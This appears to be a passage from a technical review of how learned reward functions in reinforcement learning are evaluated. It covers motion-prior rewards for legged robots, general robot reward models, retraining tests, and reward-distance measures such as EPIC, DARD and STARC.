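In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) learned a "style reward" from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd, and a real A1 robot then walked, trotted and cantered in a similar way. This well-known result is easy to mistake for reward transfer.

The style reward is the output of a discriminator that distinguishes the dog's movements from the robot's. During training, it had 65% of the weight in the total reward, and a hand-written reward for moving at the commanded speed and turning rate had the other 35%. Escontrela and colleagues trained the discriminator and the policy together in simulation for 4 billion steps, then ran the finished policy on the real robot without using either reward.

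The change from a dog's body to a robot's doesn't test the reward either. Before training, the researchers converted the dog's movements into movements of the robot's joints, so the discriminator's input always described the robot's body.

The learned reward helped the policy transfer. The table compares three simulated policies by their cost of transport, where lower is better. This is power divided by the product of weight and speed. The range covers four commanded speeds from 0.4 to 1.6 metres per second.

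| Reward used in training | Cost of transport | Average speed when told to go 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward and learned style | 0.93 to 1.12 | 1.52 m/s |
| Complex hand-designed reward | 1.37 to 1.54 | 1.67 m/s |
| Speed reward only | 5.18 to 14.03 | 1.61 m/s |

The policy trained without a style reward followed the speed commands closely by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which exploits errors in the simulator. Escontrela and colleagues considered this policy too dangerous to run on the robot. The learned style reward kept the policy to movements that a real robot can make, though its speeds were slightly lower.

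Randomising the training conditions also helped. The simulator varied the friction and the robot's mass and motor strength, and gave the robot sudden pushes, so that at least some training conditions would resemble those on the real robot. If the policy had failed on hardware, changing the ranges of these variations might have fixed it without changing the style reward.

### What happens when the motion reward is frozen?

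*ASE* (2022), a study of simulated characters, reuses a discriminator after training. It first trains a low-level policy to perform many skills, together with a discriminator for natural movement. A high-level policy then learns new tasks by choosing among these skills. Its reward combines a hand-written task reward with the output of the discriminator, whose parameters are now fixed.

The paper also warns that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often exploit its quirks and move unnaturally. Here the low-level policy probably limits this problem, because the new policy can only combine skills that already look fairly natural. Reusing the discriminator this way is a milder test than using it to train a policy from scratch that controls every joint directly.

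Newer motion rewards do not use a discriminator. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes the score-matching motion prior of Mu and colleagues (2025), in which a diffusion model learns from reference movements before policy training begins. The method adds noise to the policy's movement at several fixed levels, measures how well the model removes it, and rewards small errors. The 2026 paper keeps this model frozen and adds a smaller trainable part that accounts for context.

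Even with a frozen model, the reward can change during training because the original method divides each error by its running average. The same movement can earn a different reward as the policy improves. This mainly changes the reward's scale, so the shift is smaller than a discriminator's, but repeating the training with a new policy would not produce an identical sequence of rewards.

### General reward models for robots

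Since 2025, several groups have trained large reward models meant to work for many tasks and, in some cases, many robots. Such a model typically receives a video and a written instruction and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) groups the methods by the source of the estimate. Some use an existing image-and-language model unchanged, for example by measuring how well the current image matches the instruction. Others learn from the order of events or from comparisons, fine-tune a model to predict progress, or construct the reward with a program. According to the survey, scores from an unchanged model are not calibrated measures of progress.

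The table lists five models that learn from robot data. The descriptions draw partly on *Dream2Reward* (2026), which proposes another model, trained on successful demonstrations.

| Reward model | Date | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | May 2025 | Progress in a few demonstrations, and failures made by rewinding runs |
| VLAC | September 2025 | Robot data with negative and mismatched examples |
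| Robo-Dopamine | December 2025 | Step-by-step progress in 35 million samples from real robots, simulation and videos of people |
| RoboReward | January 2026 | Levels of progress, with relabelled and shortened runs |
| Robometer | March 2026 | Progress in each frame, and comparisons between whole runs |

Most of these methods add bad behaviour to the data. For example, rewinding a recording of a robot picking up a cup makes it appear to put the cup back, which gives the model an example of lost progress. *Robometer* (2026) compares whole runs and can also learn from failed ones. Including bad behaviour addresses the narrow coverage that may have spoiled many rewards learned from expert demonstrations alone. But the models then learn from labels and comparisons as well as demonstrations, so their successes are only indirect evidence about IRL.

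*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its learned reward improved pretrained policies on real two-armed robots by a factor of five, and that the method beat its baselines by a factor of two in simulation. The method first uses the learned reward to train a policy on recorded demonstrations, then fine-tunes the policy for a new variation of the task. The fivefold improvement could be a rise from 4% to 20% or from 20% to 100%.

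Fine-tuning a pretrained policy makes sense on hardware, where training is slow and a clumsy robot can break things. But it is an easier test of the reward than starting from a random policy, because the pretrained policy already does roughly the right thing and may never reach the situations a random policy starts in.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports higher success rates in simulation and on real robots. Its general reward model adapts to each new task before reinforcement learning starts, so the policy isn't trained on the reward the model originally learned. The method then adds the adapted reward to another reward as shaping that doesn't change the optimal policy, so the other reward has to define the task. The improvement is therefore evidence that the learned model makes training faster or easier, as the evolved shaping term did in EvIL, but not that the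 model alone specifies the goal.

Neither procedure is a retraining test, since ReWiND's lacks the random start and Robo-Dopamine's lacks the unchanged reward.

Another way to evaluate these models is to check how well they score recorded runs. *RoboReward* (2026) compares 22 vision-language models across many tasks and types of robot, and provides a benchmark for scoring complete episodes. Such a benchmark can cover far more robots than any laboratory could train. But it can't show what a policy will do when it optimises the score, and the learned rewards in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments failed when policies optimised them.

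New models are still appearing quickly. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites ProcVLM (May 2026), DenseReward (July 2026) and VLM-AR3L (July 2026). DenseReward also generates artificial failures, so interest in coverage continues.

### Learning in simulation and optimising on hardware

The most direct test between simulation and reality would be to learn a reward from behaviour in a simulator, freeze it and use it to train a new policy on a real robot. Guided cost learning learned its costs from demonstrations on a real PR2 arm, and the LittleDog and Crusher projects used human advice about real ground. XIRL trained its policies only in simulation, and the motion-prior study by Escontrela and colleagues transferred a policy rather than a reward. None of these five projects ran the direct test, but they are too few to conclude that nobody has.

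Robo-Dopamine comes closer because its training data include simulated runs. But it mixes them with real runs and adapts the reward before use, so success on a real robot would not show that the simulated data alone were enough.

Researchers have practical reasons to avoid the direct test. Escontrela and colleagues' policy needed the equivalent of 4.2 years of experience, which the simulator produced in 16 hours. A real robot would also have to withstand early training, when a random policy makes it flail. The PR2 experiments needed only minutes of movement for cost learning, but they involved five-second tasks, simple controllers and a starting point close to the demonstrations.

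An engineer with a good simulator can use the frozen reward to train a new policy there and then copy the policy to the robot. This tests the reward only in the simulator. Whether the policy then works on the robot depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

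## What can a retrained policy's score prove about the reward?

A high score shows that a learned reward was good enough for one training algorithm, with one amount of training, in one target environment, but not that it equals the true reward. A low score is harder to interpret, because a bad reward, a weak algorithm or too little training could each produce it. Several groups have proposed comparing rewards directly, without training a policy, but the best-known measure can miss a misleading reward that retraining exposes.

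### When any reward would pass

Gleave and colleagues describe a target environment in which the agent jumps to a random state at every step, regardless of its action. If the true reward depends only on the state, every policy has the same expected return. A newly trained policy would therefore match the oracle whatever reward it trained on, including the true reward with its sign reversed.

Benchmarks are rarely this extreme, but a milder version is easy to miss. Suppose the oracle scores 100 in some target and a random policy scores 95. A policy trained on an unrelated reward would reach about 95% of the oracle's score, which looks like a success if the random policy's score isn't reported.

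A wrong reward can also pass a retraining test in an environment where actions matter. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If the agent always moves as intended, both rewards have the same best policy, so retraining can't distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff moves from the middle row to the top one, where it incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4. Adding slips reveals the difference, but another change to the grid might not.

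The training algorithm matters too, because a weak one may never find the behaviour that scores highest under a flawed reward. McKinney and colleagues point to experiments by Pan and colleagues on hand-written rewards, where larger policies sometimes scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. A reward that passes a retraining test with a small policy network could therefore fail with a larger one.

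Too little training can also hide a flaw in the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the method had used while correcting the reward. The paper advises retraining with the same number of steps. This suits a user who wants a working policy, but a test that stops at that point can fail to detect that the reward is maximized by the wrong behavior.

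### What a low score can mean

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) shows how much training alone can change a policy's score. In its Bouncing Balls task, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 9.61 (standard error 0.41), while those trained on the same reward plus potential shaping averaged 12.0 (standard error 0.20). Both rewards have the same optimal policies, so the first group scored 20% lower only because its reward was harder to learn from.

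Three controls help separate the explanations. The one that takes the least work is to train an oracle with the same algorithm for the same number of steps. In Bouncing Balls, however, the reward arrives only near the goal, which held back the ordinary oracle, so an oracle trained on a shaped version of that reward would be a better reference.

Another control is to train on the frozen reward with several algorithms. If one succeeds, the reward can produce good behaviour, and any algorithm that failed did not find it. If all fail, the reward is the most likely cause, though the algorithms may share a weakness. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes one where the agent must make ten correct two-way choices in a row before it gets any reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so many algorithms would struggle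 even with the true reward.

McKinney and colleagues trained the new half-cheetah policies with the same algorithm as the co-trained ones, so a change of algorithm can't explain the difference between them. But the experiment doesn't show how the reward would work with a more powerful algorithm, though they give training with one as a use for a learned reward.

The third control is to retrain a policy in the environment where the reward was learned. Without it, a reward that can't train a new policy in any environment can be mistaken for one that failed to transfer, as happened with the AIRL maze rewards.

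### A constant reward can keep a robot on its feet

Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls. Algorithms usually treat everything after the fall as worth zero, so the sign of the reward can affect whether the robot learns to stay up. A reward of 1 at every step contains no information about the task, but training on it still teaches the robot to stay up. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that falls after 50 steps earns about 39.5, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps earns almost 100. If the reward is −1 at every step, the robot does best by falling immediately.

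In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a hopper policy with a GAIL discriminator fixed at 0.5 for every state and action, so the usual reward, −log(1 − D), was 0.69 at every step. Without any demonstrations or reward learning, the policy scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. This was in effect a retraining test of a reward that contained no information about the task, and it still gave a respectable result.

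The same reward can fail in a task that the agent should finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while a policy returns to state 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator outputs 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, which gives rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount of 0.99, the expert's run has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44. If the reward stayed fixed, moving between states 1 and 2 forever would have a return of about 35.

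In a simulated robot-arm task that rewards speed, the uncorrected version of this reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. The opposite choice, log D, is always negative, which makes agents end their runs early in tasks where they should survive.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias, and argues that a reward that can take either sign avoids both. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that its agent still learns to end runs early, because the discriminator easily recognises the policy's steps at the start of training and most rewards are therefore negative. They add a final state that the agent enters when a run ends, and learn a reward for that state too.

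The theorem about AIRL guarantees that it recovers the true reward only "up to a constant". When a policy is retrained on the frozen reward, this constant is harmless if all runs have the same length, but if runs can end early, it can determine whether the robot stays up or falls. An experimenter who learns a reward for the final state must therefore freeze that reward too and use it in retraining.

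Freire and colleagues tested for these biases with two three-state tasks. In one, every step gives a reward of 1, so the agent should keep going. In the other, every step gives −1, so it should stop. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task but did worse than a random policy in the second, while another implementation succeeded in the second and failed in the first. An average over ordinary robot tasks could have hidden these failures. Researchers can avoid these biases by giving every run a fixed length, or measure them by training another policy on a constant reward. The standard half-cheetah task doesn't end early, so these biases can't explain results on it.

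### Choices that use the true reward

In a retraining test, the learning algorithm has no access to the true reward, but the people who tune it often do. Hussenot and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, object that most work on imitation assumes the true reward is available for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Anyone who had that reward could train a policy on it directly, without demonstrations. They trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments and found that the algorithms were sensitive to these settings, but that substitutes for the true reward often led to good enough choices.

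The practice continues in *SynIL* (2026), which learns rewards from imperfect demonstrations and reports setting one parameter of the reward method by hand to maximise the correlation with the true reward. Choosing when to stop training, or which run to freeze, can have the same effect. Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five AIRL runs by true return, and Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward from each game's most successful run. Such selection would make a success less convincing, but the rewards still failed in the maze and in three of the games, and those failures are more convincing because of it.

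The form of the true reward can also favour a method. The tabular problems of Fu and colleagues suited state-only AIRL because the true reward ignored actions. The ant's true reward depends on actions only slightly, through a penalty for large torques. A harder test would make the penalty on actions large enough to change the best behaviour, for example with a robot so heavy that running is no longer worth the energy.

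Finally, nearly all of these experiments used demonstrations from trained policies rather than people. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices across more than 500,000 trained agents in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), using both artificial and human demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that algorithms developed on them may perform poorly on human demonstrations. They studied imitation, not reward transfer, but the same differences between artificial and human demonstrations arise when learning a reward.

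### Few rewards, borrowed baselines and one target

Chance affects a retraining test both when the algorithm learns the reward and when a new policy trains on it. Gleave and colleagues trained nine policies on a single AIRL reward of each kind, which gives a precise score for each reward but little information about other rewards the algorithm might learn. McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards per setting and trained five policies on each. Policies trained on the same reward share its faults, so the 50 policies in each setting are not 50 independent tests. A study should therefore report the spread between rewards separately from the spread between policies trained on the same reward.

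The choice of implementation can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In a DERAIL task where an agent has to follow a curve, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert and another did worse than random, averaged over 15 seeds. A method that outperforms one implementation of AIRL may therefore not outperform others.

Unequal tuning causes a similar problem. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi and colleagues ran AIRL and GAIL with the settings their inventors had suggested, but chose separate settings for reward learning and policy learning in their own method. Using published settings is better than copying published scores, as Ni and colleagues did, but settings that suited one experiment may not suit another. Arulkumaran and Lillrank took a better approach in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, where they implemented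 a range of imitation algorithms in one set-up and tuned them all automatically. The same procedure would work for retraining if the tuning didn't use the true reward.

Testing on only one altered target also limits what can be concluded about the reward. Fu and colleagues tested one moved wall and one damaged ant. A reward that works with a wall on the left may fail with two walls, and OPIRL's reward did far better on an ant with shortened legs than on one with long legs. An experimenter who tested only one of those ants would have reached a conclusion that depended on which ant they chose.

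### Comparing two rewards without training a policy

Someone who knows the true reward can also compare it with the learned one directly. Comparing their numerical values is misleading, partly because scaling a reward changes its values without changing the best policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the opposite problem, where two rewards differ very little but rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, one reward might be 0.001 in a single state and the other −0.001 in that state, while both are zero everywhere else.

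EPIC, the distance proposed by Gleave and colleagues, avoids this in three steps.

1. Remove the shaping from each reward. For a transition from s to s′ by action a, the adjusted reward is

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

   where S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, and the three are independent. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts the second from the first, so the potential cancels. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way.
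2. Choose a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and calculate both adjusted rewards on it.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two. Correlation ignores differences in scale, so no separate rescaling is necessary. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.707 if the adjusted rewards are uncorrelated, and 1 for exactly opposed rewards.

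Gleave and colleagues calculated EPIC distances between the true reward and the maze rewards they later used in retraining. They used transitions from random actions, an expert and a mixture of the two. The table gives the distances in thousandths. The last row is Mirage, the deliberately misleading reward.

| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
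| Fitted to preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| AIRL, state-action | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

In both the original and the altered maze, the distances correctly separate the two learned rewards that trained good policies from the two that did not. They also show that the AIRL rewards were far from the true reward, with the state-action version further from it than an uncorrelated reward would be.

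Random actions seldom take an agent to the spot behind the wall where Mirage is too high, although Gleave and colleagues describe them as covering the maze broadly. An expert almost never goes there. With data from either source, Mirage had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than any learned reward did, even though policies trained on Mirage scored about −30. The problem showed up only with the mixture of the two, because its runs often went around the wall and then strayed from the expert's path.

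The theory behind EPIC leaves room for this failure. Gleave and colleagues prove that the true return lost by optimising the learned reward is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × EPIC distance / (1 − γ).

For every transition, K times its share of the data must be at least its share, at any time step, of the runs of either reward's optimal policy. A policy optimal for Mirage spends its time at a spot that rarely appears in the data, so K is enormous and the bound rules out nothing. The bound is loose even when the data are spread evenly. On a grid of 100 cells with four actions, K can be as large as 40,000. If the reward has a similar size everywhere, the bound then rules something out only when the distance is below about 0.000003.

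Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test of a reward, including retraining, can evaluate it only on the transitions the test visits. But retraining has an advantage because it drives the policy towards places where the learned reward is high, so it found the mirage without anyone knowing where to look. EPIC could get some of this benefit if experimenters added the retrained policy's runs to the coverage distribution.

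### When the comparison uses impossible moves

The shaping step in EPIC pairs random states, so it includes moves no agent could make, such as a robot jumping across a room. Gleave and colleagues did this on purpose, because a move impossible in the source may be possible in the target. Wulfe and colleagues object that a learned reward was not trained on such moves, so its values for them may be arbitrary.

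Wulfe and colleagues propose a dynamics-aware distance, DARD, that changes only the shaping step. It uses a next state that the dynamics, or a learned model of them, would produce from the current state, instead of a random one. They compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls and in Reacher, where a simulated two-jointed arm has to touch a target. The table shows the Reacher results, averaged over five seeds. Distances are measured from the true reward on data from random actions and given in thousandths.

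| Reward | EPIC | DARD | True return of new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible moves | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to labels, including impossible moves | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
| Fitted to labels, possible moves only | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

By EPIC distance, the preference reward was slightly closer to the true reward than the fourth reward was, but policies trained on it scored less than half as much as those trained on the fourth. DARD ranked the two correctly. In Bouncing Balls, two rewards fitted to labels produced equally good policies, but their EPIC distances were 14.4 and 690. Only the reward with the distance of 14.4 had impossible moves in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues chose input features for that task that make errors on such moves likely, so the gap may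 be smaller elsewhere.

These results contradict the maze results less than they appear to. A reward that gives meaningless values to impossible moves still works as long as those moves stay impossible, but flagging it with EPIC is appropriate if the dynamics could change in any way. DARD relies on the dynamics staying similar. Neither assumption quite suits reward transfer. A reasonable compromise would be to calculate DARD with the target's dynamics, where they are known.

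DARD distances also need careful interpretation. In Reacher, return did not fall when the distance rose from 30.9 to 49.7, but it fell by about 50 points when the distance rose by a smaller amount, from 49.7 to 63.5. The ranking was informative, but the size of the distance didn't show where failure would begin. Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD works poorly if all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate. Their example is the same point maze in which EPIC did well.

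### Newer distances

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between reward functions for a single environment with known dynamics. It argues that retraining takes a lot of computation and can't separate faults in the reward from faults in the training. It also shows that EPIC doesn't limit the worst-case loss, which the paper defines over all pairs of policies, not just optimal ones. This definition matters in practice because trained policies are rarely optimal.

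STARC distances also remove shaping and scale, but they treat two rewards as equivalent if they have the same average over the next states that the dynamics produce. One version converts each reward into

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V gives the values of the states under some fixed policy, calculated with the same reward. This is the advantage from the two-route example. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) summarises the result in two terms. The distance is sound, meaning that a small distance is enough to guarantee a low worst-case loss, and complete, meaning that a low worst-case loss requires a small distance. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC to within constant factors.

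Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could be complete in this sense for arbitrary environments, because actions might make no difference in the target environment. STARC avoids this objection by measuring distance for one fixed environment. If actions make no difference in that environment, STARC gives any two state-only rewards a distance of zero, which is correct there but not useful for other environments.

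In the two-route example, the frozen advantage reward has a STARC distance of zero from the true reward under the source dynamics, because both rank all policies in the same order. The distance is positive only under the target dynamics, where the frozen reward sends the agent to the wall. EPIC shows a difference even in the source, where the distance is about 0.38 if all states and available moves have equal weight.

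*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts this kind of comparison to data covering few of the possible transitions, and again proves a limit on the loss from optimising the wrong reward. Robot data are usually this sparse, so the adaptation addresses a practical weakness of EPIC.

All these distances require the true reward or a good substitute, which restricts them to benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when the true reward is unknown, researchers could learn rewards with several methods and look for clusters, since methods that agree are more likely to be right. But methods trained on the same demonstrations can make the same mistake.

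### Looking at what the reward responds to

Inspecting a learned reward requires someone who knows the task, but not a formula for the true reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied two techniques to rewards that take images as input. Saliency maps show which parts of an image change the reward most when altered slightly. Counterfactual inputs are invented scenes used to test a guess about the rule the reward follows.

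In one task, the true reward was 1 if an agent covered a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners, and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues fitted a learned reward to these values on an expert's runs. A saliency map suggested that the learned reward used only the image after each move, in which the block is hidden if the agent has reached it. They guessed that the rule was "0 if a goal block is visible, otherwise 1". When they deleted the block from the scene, the learned reward rose to nearly 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second block, the learned reward stayed near 0 even when the agent reached one of the two.

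Michaud and colleagues then trained new policies in an altered environment with a goal in both corners. The learned reward gave very different values from the true one, but policies trained on it scored almost the same as the oracle's. Someone who checked only those scores would have concluded that the reward transferred successfully, even though its rule was wrong. The researchers also describe an environment where the mistake would matter, because touching a certain object removes all the goal blocks. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of zero.

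Inspection has the opposite weakness, since it can raise false alarms. For the video game Seaquest, the learned reward relied on the score display. Removing the display made the reward much noisier, but a new policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display present, the scores were 712 and 1,746, so the learned reward did no worse relative to the true one after losing its main cue. As Michaud and colleagues note, a saliency map treats every change in the output as important, while only some changes affect the best policy. Inspection is most useful for suggesting which targets to test next.

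The papers that criticize retraining or propose alternatives are not all independent sources. Adam Gleave is an author of the EPIC, DERAIL and STARC papers, the paper by McKinney and colleagues, and this paper on inspection. Wulfe and colleagues are a separate group, but they build on the EPIC paper and raise the same main objection to retraining, so they are not independent support either.

### What a convincing transfer study would report

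- The scores of the co-trained policy and of fresh policies in the source environment, before any results from the target.
- In each target, the scores of a random policy, a copied source policy and an oracle trained with the same algorithm and number of steps as the fresh policies.
- Several independently learned rewards and several fresh policies for each, with the spread between rewards shown separately.
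- Results from at least two reinforcement learning algorithms, with curves of both learned and true return that continue well beyond the training used to learn the reward.
- Runs of fixed length, or the score of a policy trained on a constant reward.
- How the experimenters chose settings, stopping times and runs, whether they used the true reward to do so, and whether the baselines received the same tuning.
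- Several targets that differ in kind and difficulty, including some where the cost of actions matters.
- A distance from the true reward, calculated on data that include the fresh policies' own runs.
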